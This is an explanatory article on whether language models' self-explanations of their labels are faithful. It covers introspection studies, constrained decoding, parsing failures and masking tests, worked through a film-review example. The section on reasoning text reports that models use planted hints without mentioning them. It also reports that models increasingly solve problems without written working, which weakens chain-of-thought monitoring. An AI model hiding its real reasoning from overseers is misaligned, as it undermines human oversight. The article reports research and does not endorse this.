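A model that writes a score for "education" hasn't classified the review without that word, so it has to infer the word's effect on the label. While it writes the explanation, its attention layers draw on activations from earlier positions, including the one that produced the label, and these may help it infer the effect. Madsen and colleagues also point out that the same parameters produce the label and the explanation, so the model could in principle simulate its own classification. They add that it might not need to, because if a model imitates people well both when it labels reviews and when it explains the labels, its explanations could match its behaviour without any access to its workings.

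One way to separate these possibilities is to check whether a model describes itself better than another model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment it describes, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour.

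In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They found that models judged their own temperature settings no better than those of other models.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that self-explanations help predict a model's behaviour. To test whether any sensible explanation would work as well, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. The model's own explanations consistently led to better predictions. This could mean, as the researchers suggest, that the model has access to its internal reasoning. It could also mean that the explanation states a rule, such as how many years in a job are enough, and that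 the same model tends to apply that rule again.

More direct tests change the model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. They sometimes did, and could name the concept. Some models could also use their earlier activations to tell their own output from words someone else had put in their reply. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

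In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a model could pass the insertion test by detecting that something was unusual, without detecting that anyone had changed its activations. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these prompts' effects as changes to their activations, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not test the model Lindsey used because it isn't accessible outside Anthropic.

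They also re-examined an experiment in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. Similarly, if any model could name "entertainment" and "education" just by reading a film review, one model naming them is little evidence about how that model reached its label.

Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its internal states as internal states, not just use them. This requirement matters for claims about self-awareness, but much less to a user who wants to know which words influenced the output, because a correct list of those words is useful however the model produced it.

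In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to give correct explanations. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without them. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. On new questions, the copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict the same Qwen model's answers.

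Without this training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right only 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that roughly half the answers would change. These results suggest that an ordinary self-explanation can omit a decisive part of the input even when the model could learn to report it.

The method still requires deletions, because someone has to measure their effects to create the training examples. It also requires the ability to train the model. The experiment covered only one simple kind of hint, so a model trained on it might not be able to name the decisive words in a film review. Li and colleagues say that high-stakes uses still need checks with more rigorous methods.

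Prompting seems a poor substitute for training. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* reports that models writing counterfactuals did not spontaneously predict how they would label the edited text, and that telling them to did not significantly improve the results. For now, users should treat an ordinary self-explanation as a guess about which words matter, and check it by changing those words.

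### Reasoning text as an explanation

Reasoning text is a form of explain-then-predict, so it can influence the answer. Customers often can't read it in full, and even the full text can leave out factors that influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in prompts. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

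The better a model gets at solving problems without writing anything down, the less its reasoning text needs to contain. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of its tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. This ability will probably keep growing, because Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that predict text better also reason better without written working.

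Labelling a short film review is much easier than solving those maths problems. With a current model, the label "positive" may in effect be fixed before the model writes its first word about "entertainment" and "education". Reasoning text is more likely to show what produced the answer when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps.

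## Getting the explanation in a usable format

A program that highlights the decisive words in a review needs an exact list of them. Attribution software provides this automatically because it scores every part of the input. When a model writes its own explanation, the format depends on how well the model follows instructions.

### How generated explanations go wrong

Models often name far too many words. When Brandl and Eberle first asked for the words in a film review that supported the label, the models returned about 80% of the review, while people had marked about 30%. A list that long explains very little, so the researchers capped it at the number of words people had marked in each review. Some models still exceeded the limit, and some wrote invalid JSON, the structured text format specified in the prompt.

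| Model | Replies over the word limit | Replies with invalid JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 11% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% | 37% |

Broken syntax and naming too many words are largely separate problems. Mistral 7B nearly always got the syntax right but named too many words in a third of its replies. Brandl and Eberle sent replies with broken syntax to Llama 3 for correction. This is convenient, but the correcting model could also change the words, and the explanation would then come partly from that model.

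Models also leave words out. In one example from Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT was supposed to score every word and punctuation mark of a review that ends "You experience it as you watch." The review has 19, but ChatGPT's list has 18 entries because it skipped the last "you". A program that matches scores to words by position would give that "you" the 0.4 meant for "watch", and "watch" the 0.1 meant for the full stop. Matching by spelling doesn't work well either, because "you" appears three times in the review.

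Fayyaz and colleagues had to adapt their parser, the code that reads the reply, to each model, because a model might, for example, separate words with commas when they had asked for vertical bars. Models also returned the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the input. For the sentences about children playing soccer, where annotators had marked "five" and "ten", Mistral 7B returned "Five children" and "ten children". A program that compares the lists item by item would find no match, although a person would see nearly the same answer.

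All these models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones still break formats. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models to join the last letters of eight names and return a JSON object with their reasoning and the answer. Qwen3-8B produced a readable object every time. The newer Qwen3.5-27B failed 17.6% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B failed 39.6%. Some replies had a long explanation before the object, and others had the object inside a Markdown code fence, the rows of backticks that mark a block of code.

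Nguyen and colleagues counted a code fence as a failure because the prompt hadn't asked for one. A developer can remove the fence with one line of code, so a more lenient parser would have found fewer failures in the same replies. The choice of parser can matter more than the choice of model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used three rules to extract the final numbers from one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's answers to maths problems. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.4% accuracy, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave only 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the working. An explanation parser that searches the whole reply for words from the review would make a similar mistake, counting every "that" and "of" in the model's commentary as a named word.

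The failure rate also depends on the task. Llama 3 8B never produced a readable object in the test with eight names, but the closely related Llama 3.1 8B wrote valid tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, every time in one of Verma's tests. The best closed models probably fail less often than any of these, but a published rate for another task is a poor guide to how often they will return a clean list of words from a review.

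### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents many of these failures by blocking every token that would break the required format. The developer writes a schema, a description of the fields a reply must have and the values each field can take. For the film review, the schema might require a label that is either "positive" or "negative", and a list of whole numbers from 1 to 8 that identify words. The software turns this schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at any point in the reply. It then repeats four steps for each token:

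1. The model computes its probabilities for the whole vocabulary as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows after the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the reply and starts again.

If *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens, an allowed token *t* gets the new probability

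p′(*t*) = p(*t*) / *Z*.

Suppose a model's probabilities for the first token of its reply are 0.6 for an opening brace, 0.3 for "Here" and 0.1 for a code fence. The required format allows only the brace, so its probability becomes 1. At the label, the model gives "positive" 0.85, "mixed" 0.10 and "negative" 0.05. Blocking "mixed" leaves a total of 0.90, so rescaling raises "positive" to 0.944 and "negative" to 0.056. Anyone measuring logprobs on a constrained reply therefore needs to know whether the API reports them before or after rescaling.

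Customers can't enforce an output format themselves through a text API, because the enforcing software has to act before the model picks each token. Several providers offer this as a feature, often called structured outputs. Of the three providers whose models Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested in *The Format Tax*, only OpenAI had an API that could enforce formats other than JSON.

The software checks whether each token is allowed, but doesn't consider how likely the model was to write the rest of the reply. Suppose the schema lets the model name only words that appear in the review, and the model would write "entertaining" with a probability of 0.6, "education" with 0.3 and "entertainment" with 0.1. Only "entertaining" isn't in the review. But if the tokenizer splits the longer words after "entertain", that first piece is allowed and has a probability of 0.7. Once the software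 has picked it, "ment" is the only allowed ending. The reply is "entertainment" 70% of the time and "education" 30% of the time. If the software instead discarded whole replies that broke the rule and generated new ones, the reply would be "education" 75% of the time.

"Entertainment" is at least close to what the model was going to write. But if the model writes "un" as the start of "unoriginal", which isn't in the review, it might end up naming "unforgettable" because that word does appear there. Researchers have developed methods that more closely match the model's probabilities for whole valid replies, but Lee and colleagues note that sampling from those probabilities exactly is impractical.

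### What a schema can guarantee

| Requirement | What can check it |
|---|---|
| The reply is valid JSON | The schema |
| The label is "positive" or "negative" | The schema |
| Every number refers to a word in the review | The schema, or the developer's code |
| The list has exactly two entries, with no repeats | The developer's code, and the schema if the provider supports such rules |
| The label matches the one the model gave earlier | The developer's code |
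| The named words influenced the label | Only an experiment that changes the input |

The last row matters most to someone who wants an explanation, and no schema can help with it. Tool calls have the same limitation. In Verma's tests, enforcing a schema made all of Qwen3-8B's tool calls valid, up from 84.5%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose calls were already valid, enforcement made no difference to correctness.

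*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of a reply that matches the schema but is wrong. Asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced a calendar entry with the right date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. The schema allowed any whole number of minutes, so it could not catch the error. Similarly, a list that gives "that" and "of" as the decisive words in the film review would pass every format check.

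Enforcing a schema can make an explanation harder to check. If a model's explanation cites "acting" when the review never mentions acting, a parser can flag the mistake. If the schema allows only the eight words of the review, the model has to pick one of them, and the parser can't detect the mistake.

Providers usually support only part of the schema language, and that part changes over time. For an explanation tool, a developer should check the limits on list length and the number of permitted values. One test is to send a schema that allows exactly two entries, with an instruction to list five. Another is to send the schema for the longest document the tool will handle. If the schema lists every word number, a 600-word article needs 600 permitted values. It's often simpler to allow any whole number and check the range in code.

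A schema also can't guarantee that the reply finishes. If generation reaches the maximum number of tokens after "[6,", every token fits the grammar but the result isn't valid JSON. Even with enforcement, 6.2% of Qwen3.5-27B's replies in the test with eight names were unreadable, and the length limit is a likely cause. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because their reasoning can count towards the same limit. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B a limit of 256 tokens with reasoning switched on, it used them all on reasoning and wrote no answer. APIs normally report why generation stopped, and the developer's code should check that before reading the reply.

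Refusals need separate handling. Some systems return a refusal outside the schema, which leaves nothing to parse. If the system enforces the schema even for refusals, a model that would have declined has to fill in the fields, perhaps with arbitrary words. Adding "cannot tell" to the permitted labels gives the model a valid way to decline. This is useful in tests that delete words from a review, because models sometimes refuse to judge the garbled text.

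### What the format does to accuracy

Requiring a format can also make a model's answers worse. Researchers disagree about how much, and about whether the harm comes from asking for the format or from enforcing it.

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy lost in formatted replies to asking for a format, rather than to enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models maths, science and logic problems, first with no required format and then with one of four formats. With full instructions and examples in the prompt, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The formatted replies were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. This suggests that the format disrupted the working the models needed to solve the problems.

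Newer closed models mostly avoided this loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But when the API forced GPT-5.4 nano to reply in XML, another structured format, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholder text instead of the solution. Enforced JSON did no harm on the same problems, so JSON is the safer choice for an explanation too.

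Verma reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On 200 school maths problems, asking for JSON changed accuracy by only a few percentage points in either direction. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 80.5% to 55.2%.

Three of the studies tested Qwen3-8B on maths, and their results differ widely:

| Study | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
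|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, competition maths | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| Verma, school maths | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, school maths | 88.8% | 56.7% | 90.9% |

In the last row, "free text" means that Qwen3-8B reasoned freely and a larger model then put its answer into JSON.

The studies disagree partly because they score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if their program can't read it, so much of the rise from 56.7% to 90.9% probably comes from replies becoming readable. Lee and colleagues give credit for a correct answer in any format, so enforcing a format can't raise the score by making replies readable, and any harm it does is easier to see.

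Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Let *Y* be the correct reply, made up of several tokens, and let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t*. If the schema allows *Y*, its probability under enforcement is

p′(*Y*) = p(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ · *Z*₂ · … · *Z*_T).

No *Z*ₜ is greater than 1, so the probability of the correct reply cannot fall. In the earlier illustration, the opening brace followed by "positive" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. Dividing by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 gives 0.944.

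The proof is sound, but it assumes that the model has already finished reasoning and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a constraint could help or hurt when it also shapes the reasoning. The proof therefore doesn't contradict Verma's result for Llama, or Lee and colleagues' finding that formatted replies contain less reasoning.

Ray tested very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters in the main experiment, using a schema that left room only for the answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. Replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that were both valid and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in a form that software couldn't use.

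The calendar test is stronger evidence that enforcement itself can do harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B's entries were all valid with or without schema enforcement, but enforcement cut the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. This task is closer than a maths problem to picking out words from a review, because the model only has to copy details from the request. But the result comes from one very small model and may not carry over to larger ones.

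The most relevant evidence on the label itself comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who had four models classify film reviews. Allowing only "Positive" or "Negative" left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth. But accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when the prompt asked for those words and the software allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". A schema should therefore use exactly the same labels as the prompt.

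These four studies scored answers, tool calls and, in Lee and colleagues' case, the quality of longer writing, but not explanations. It is still unknown whether requiring a format makes a model name the wrong words. In 2023, Huang and colleagues chose a Python format that was easy to parse, but they thought such unnatural output might make the scores less faithful to the model's reasoning. A developer can test this by collecting explanations of the same labels in free text and in JSON, and comparing how often deleting the named words changes the label.

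### A procedure that catches failures

**Number the words.** After the model has given its label, the follow-up message can list the review as "1 Offers, 2 that, 3 rare, 4 combination, 5 of, 6 entertainment, 7 and, 8 education" and ask for the numbers of the two most important words. Numbers distinguish repeated words and rule out phrases such as "Five children". But a wrong number is hard to spot, since a model that means "rare" might write 4. It's safer to ask for both the number and the word, and to let the model write the word freely so that the two can disagree:

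```
{"reason": "The review praises the film for two qualities.",
 "words": [{"number": 6, "word": "entertainment"},
           {"number": 8, "word": "education"}]}
```

**Letting the model reason before it formats can help.** The "reason" field comes first so that it can influence the list. Another option is to ask for the explanation in ordinary prose, then have the model convert it to JSON in a second request. On the problems in Lee and colleagues' study, answering first and formatting afterwards significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Switching on reasoning within a single request improved accuracy in 43 but worsened it in 11. With a separate prose explanation, the developer can also compare the final list against it.

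**Code should validate the response even when its format is enforced.** It should check that generation finished normally, the JSON parses, the list has the right length, no number repeats, and each number matches its word. It can make harmless repairs, such as removing a code fence or ignoring capital letters, if the developer chooses them before seeing the results, but it should never guess the intended word.

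**Developers should retry only a few times.** Telling the model what was wrong, for example "number 4 is 'combination', not 'rare'", is more likely to help than repeating the same request, which may produce the same mistake. If 17.6% of replies fail and each attempt is independent, two retries leave only about 0.5% unreadable. But failures tend to cluster on long or confusing inputs, so more will remain. Each retry produces a new explanation, so the developer should keep the failed replies and check whether the new explanations list different words.

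Anyone who publishes or relies on the results should know what share of replies failed at first, what share still failed after the retries, and how many of those were refusals, cut-off replies or errors in the list. These figures should appear separately for each model, next to any measure of explanation quality.

### How dropping failures biases a comparison

Discarding replies that can't be parsed and analysing only the rest can bias the results, because parsing failures are often related to what is being measured.

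Suppose a researcher compares an attribution method with self-explanations on 100 reviews, of which 60 are plainly positive or negative and 40 are mixed. The researcher masks the named words and records the flip rate, the share of cases in which the label changes. For both methods, the flip rate is 50% on plain reviews and 20% on mixed ones, so neither method is better. But the model finds mixed reviews hard to explain and returns readable lists for only 10 of them. These numbers are made up:

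| | Plain reviews | Mixed reviews | Total | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: explanations | 60 | 40 | 100 | |
| Attribution: label changes | 30 | 8 | 38 | 38.0% |
| Self-explanation: readable lists | 60 | 10 | 70 | |
| Self-explanation: label changes | 30 | 2 | 32 | 45.7% |

Self-explanations look almost eight points better only because the hardest cases are missing from their results. Counting the 30 failures as cases where the label didn't change would overcorrect, lowering the self-explanation flip rate to 32%.

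To find out which method picks better words, the researcher should compare the two on the 70 reviews where both produced an explanation. In this example, both have a flip rate of about 45.7% on those reviews. A company that needs an explanation for every review should use the 32% figure, because its customers can't use an unreadable explanation. The researcher can also report a range. If every list had been readable, the flip rate for self-explanations would be between 32% (if none of the missing 30 changed the label) and 62% (if all of them did).

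Both kinds of error occur in real studies. When Lee and colleagues first scored the maths problems with an automatic parser, formats seemed to lower accuracy by 10.1 points. Many of the answers marked wrong were correct, but the parser couldn't read them. The drop shrank to 6.6 points when a language model judged the answers instead.

Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations only when a model had labelled the text correctly. On one of the forced-labour questions, the four models' accuracy ranged from 39% to 65%, so the comparison covered a different set of articles for each model. Fayyaz and colleagues criticise earlier work for leaving out misclassified examples, and kept their own. On the pairs of sentences that included the soccer example, the three open-weight models were right only 31% to 38% of the time before further training. Leaving out the errors would have removed more than 60%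 of the data, and wrong labels are often what people most want explained.

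## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

A self-explanation or an attribution can be complete and correctly formatted but still name words that had no influence on the label. Researchers test for this by changing the input and running the model again. The tests differ in what they change and what counts as success, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

### Removing the named words, and keeping only them

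Let *f*(*x*) be the probability the model gives its original label for review *x*, and let *r* be the set of words an explanation names. Comprehensiveness is how far that probability falls when those words go:

comp = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*).

Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain:

suff = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone).

A faithful list should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing its words changes the model's output a lot, and low on sufficiency, because the output changes little when only those words are kept.

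The flip rate uses only the labels. For N reviews, it is

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[label of *x*ᵢ without *r*ᵢ ≠ label of *x*ᵢ],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

In the running example, ChatGPT gave its highest scores to "entertainment" and "education", while "rare" and "entertainment" ranked first by the illustrative gradient scores. The table shows results for both pairs and a deliberately bad pair, using the made-up figures from the deletion example and assuming that the other five words have no effect of their own. The full review has a probability of 0.92.

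| Named words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entertainment, education | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.03 | No |
| rare, entertainment | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.04 | No |
| that, of | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 | No |

ChatGPT's pair scores best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The flip test gives the same result for all three pairs, because "positive" is still the more likely label after each deletion. A customer whose API returns only text therefore needs to test many reviews to learn what two probabilities would show for a single review.

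A flip rate also means little without baselines. Masking as many random words as the explanation named shows how often the label changes just because words are missing. Masking every word shows how often the label can change at all. Two methods are comparable only if they name the same number of words, because masking more words removes more of the review.

### Checks that need only text

Madsen and colleagues designed their self-consistency checks for models that researchers can reach only through an API. The model labels a text and explains the label. A new conversation then tests the explanation:

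- If the model listed the important words, the software replaces each one with "[REDACTED]" and asks for the label again. The list passes if the model can no longer classify the text.
- If the model redacted the text itself, the software sends that copy and applies the same rule.
- If the model wrote a counterfactual edit, the edit passes if the model now gives the opposite label, as requested.

The conversation has to be new because, if the request for a negative review is still in the context, the model might answer "negative" for that reason alone. The labelling prompt also has to offer "unknown" as an answer, because Madsen and colleagues treat that answer to a review with words removed as evidence that the missing words mattered.

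For the running example, "Offers that [REDACTED] combination of [REDACTED] and [REDACTED]" passes if the model answers "unknown", and "Lacks that rare combination of entertainment and education" passes if it answers "negative".

Madsen and colleagues ran the checks on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful form for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B and redaction for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were faithful only on film reviews. Its word lists were faithful only when it answered simple questions about where someone was or judged whether one text followed from another. Rewording the prompts made little difference in most cases, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from the wording of a particular prompt.

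Madsen and colleagues point out that a model may fail a faithfulness test with one prompt and pass with another, so a failure doesn't show that the model can't explain itself.

Some researchers object that tests like these measure only consistency. A model could pass by naming the words a person would name and answering "unknown" where a person would. Passing therefore doesn't show that the explanation describes how the model computed the label.

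### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation in free prose can be tested for simulatability, which is whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer to a different input. This test suits prose because it doesn't need a set of words to mask, which prose doesn't provide. For example, the observer might see that the model labelled the film review "positive", and then have to predict its label for "Offers that rare combination of boredom and education". If the explanation said "education" mattered most, the observer would have reason to predict "positive".

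The observer makes each prediction twice, with and without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible and calls the result the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (*A*_with − *A*_without) / (1 − *A*_without),

where *A* is the share of predictions the observer gets right. If explanations raise that share from 70% to 79%, the observer has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, and the NSG is 0.3. A negative value means that the explanations misled the observer.

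Madsen and colleagues object that an observer may rely on knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. Comparing the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation removes much of this problem. But an explanation can also raise accuracy by pointing out something in the text that any model would respond to, and the gain would then be weak evidence about this particular model.

### What the direct comparisons found

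Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's self-explanations with occlusion and LIME on 100 film reviews and found that no method was clearly best. The last column gives the share of labels that changed when the researchers deleted the top-ranked word.

| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
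| Scores first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Scores first | Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Label first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Label first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Label first | Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

Occlusion has a built-in advantage in the last column because it ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction. Most of the other gaps are small, and the difference between 16% and 13% is only three reviews.

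The three methods scored about the same, but Huang and colleagues found high disagreement between every pair over which words they chose. They suggest that the tests may be too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods are mediocre and a much better explanation exists.

Good evidence suggests that the tests were weak. ChatGPT stated a confidence of 0.90 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", and still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" was left. When ChatGPT scored the words first, deleting a single word left its stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words. Deleting the highest-scored word changes the label about 25% of the time for RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned for classification.

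Fayyaz and colleagues used open-weight models, so they could compare self-explanations with gradients. Their tasks were e-SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs like the one about children playing soccer; FEVER, in which the model judges whether evidence supports a claim; and MedicalBios, in which it identifies a person's occupation from a short biography. They masked no more words than human annotators had marked. They also fine-tuned the models, training them further on each task, and repeated the test.

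These are the flip rates on e-SNLI after fine-tuning:

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Highest attention | 44% | 31% | 30% |
| Highest saliency | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| Highest input times gradient | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Random | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Marked by people | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Every word | 69% | 57% | 81% |

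Masking the words that Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B named as important had less effect than masking random words. This may be partly a format problem, because the software had less to mask when a model returned too few words or words that weren't in the text. A user would still receive a poor explanation, but the models weren't necessarily worse than chance at recognising important words.

After fine-tuning, the best attribution method was more faithful than self-explanation in every case Fayyaz and colleagues tested. They conclude that attribution is always more faithful after fine-tuning, but that isn't true of every method. Attention, for example, was slightly less faithful than Llama-2-7B's self-explanations on e-SNLI, so a user who picked the wrong attribution method could have done better by asking the model.

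Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave a different result on MedicalBios. Masking the words it named changed 37% of its answers, compared with 29% for words chosen by input times gradient and 27% for saliency. The test used only about a hundred biographies, so the lead over input times gradient amounts to roughly nine of them. For the other two models, masking the words they named still changed fewer answers than masking the words chosen by either gradient method.

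Brandl and Eberle compared self-explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on film reviews in three languages and on news articles about forced labour. They masked the words each method selected and measured the probability the model still gave to the correct answer. Self-explanations did better for some models and tasks, and LRP did better for others. Masking the words people had marked worked about as well as either method.

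These two studies also disagree about plausibility. Brandl and Eberle measured the overlap with human rationales using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose people mark "entertainment" and "education" in the running example and a method marks "rare" and "entertainment". They agree on six of the eight words, or 0.75. Two people each marking two words at random would agree on 0.625 on average, so κ is 0.125/0.375, or about 0.33.

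On English film reviews, self-explanations from three of the four models agreed with human rationales at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, and Mixtral's at 0.32 to 0.35. LRP's agreement with people was slight at best. On the forced-labour articles, the kappa for self-explanations ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and which sign of forced labour it was looking for.

Fayyaz and colleagues found that attributions were usually closer to the human rationales than self-explanations were. After fine-tuning on e-SNLI, Llama-3-8B named words that had an F1 score of 30.0 against the human rationales, barely above the 26.5 for random words, while input times gradient scored 49.2. But on MedicalBios, the words the same model named scored 59.8 and input times gradient scored 46.7. GPT-4 Turbo's self-explanations came closest to the human rationales on all three tasks.

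### Why the studies disagree

A model that gives the same answer to almost everything will make any explanation look unfaithful. Before fine-tuning on e-SNLI, masking the whole input changed none of Mistral-7B's or Llama-2-7B's answers, so no list of words could have achieved a meaningful flip rate. Fayyaz and colleagues think such label bias explains why earlier studies found that faithfulness depended so heavily on the model and the task.

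Label bias is only part of the explanation. Even before fine-tuning, masking the whole input changed 79% of Llama-3-8B's answers on e-SNLI, so most answers did depend on the input. Yet masking the words the model named changed only 15%, compared with 18% for random words and about 22% for words picked by the gradient methods.

An answer can also flip for reasons unrelated to the information removed. On FEVER before fine-tuning, masking random words changed 12.7% of Llama-3-8B's answers, but masking every word changed only 1.3%. If lost information had caused all the flips, masking every word should have caused at least as many as masking random words. Some of the flips from random masking were probably a reaction to the damaged text.

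Good performance can distort the test in the other direction. Mistral-7B was already accurate on MedicalBios, but after fine-tuning, masking the words people had marked flipped only 14% of its predictions, down from 44%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use other cues in the biographies, so it could classify them without the masked words. Film reviews with several favourable words pose the same problem.

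The choice of attribution method also affects the comparison. Brandl and Eberle link the limited effect of masking to LRP's tendency to score the task instruction highest, which may have made LRP look no better than self-explanations. Gradient methods are no more reliable as a benchmark. Input times gradient did well in Fayyaz and colleagues' tests, but it barely beat chance when Achtibat and colleagues tested it on film reviews with another Llama model.

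Researchers also haven't agreed on how to remove a word. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which the words that seemed most important changed depending on how the text was altered. Madsen and colleagues argue that their masking is sound because models did about equally well whether the model or software redacted the text. This is weak evidence, since the model has to label a text full of "[REDACTED]" in both cases.

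Finally, fine-tuning makes the test more informative but changes the model. Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on thousands of examples of labelling sentence pairs and none of explaining the labels. Its poor self-explanations may therefore be weak evidence of how well the original model, which most people use, explains itself.

### Larger models and counterfactuals

Most of these comparisons used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but model size appears to affect the results. In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that the labels the models themselves gave would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and this held after they controlled for the task, model family and prompt.

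The trend can't continue for long, because a rate can't exceed 100%. The six doublings from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters would already add 72 points.

The larger models also aimed their edits better. Kalyvas and colleagues counted how many of the changes fell inside passages that people had marked as evidence:

precision = changes inside marked passages / all changes.

This precision rose with model size (a correlation of 0.78). Closeness to the original text was more weakly correlated with size (0.32), so larger models weren't succeeding mainly by changing how much of the text they rewrote.

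But part of the improvement may come from ordinary skill at reading and writing. A large model can write and recognise a clearly negative review even if it can't identify which words led to its original label. Adding "but it is unwatchable" to the running example would probably flip the label without changing any of the words that produced the original "positive".

In one prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to name the key evidence and then edit it. This made the edits smaller and closer to the human rationales, but the edits changed the label less often. They were therefore less faithful, even though a reader judging by appearance would have preferred them.

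Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, had warned about this gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested for it in two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, using 200 food recall notices, which the models sorted by hazard, and 200 excerpts from film reviews. They masked the text a fifth at a time, once starting from the most important words and once from the least important. If an explanation is faithful, the label should change early when the most important words are masked first, and late when the least important are. The phrases the models named often matched human judgement but did not fully reflect the models' decisions.

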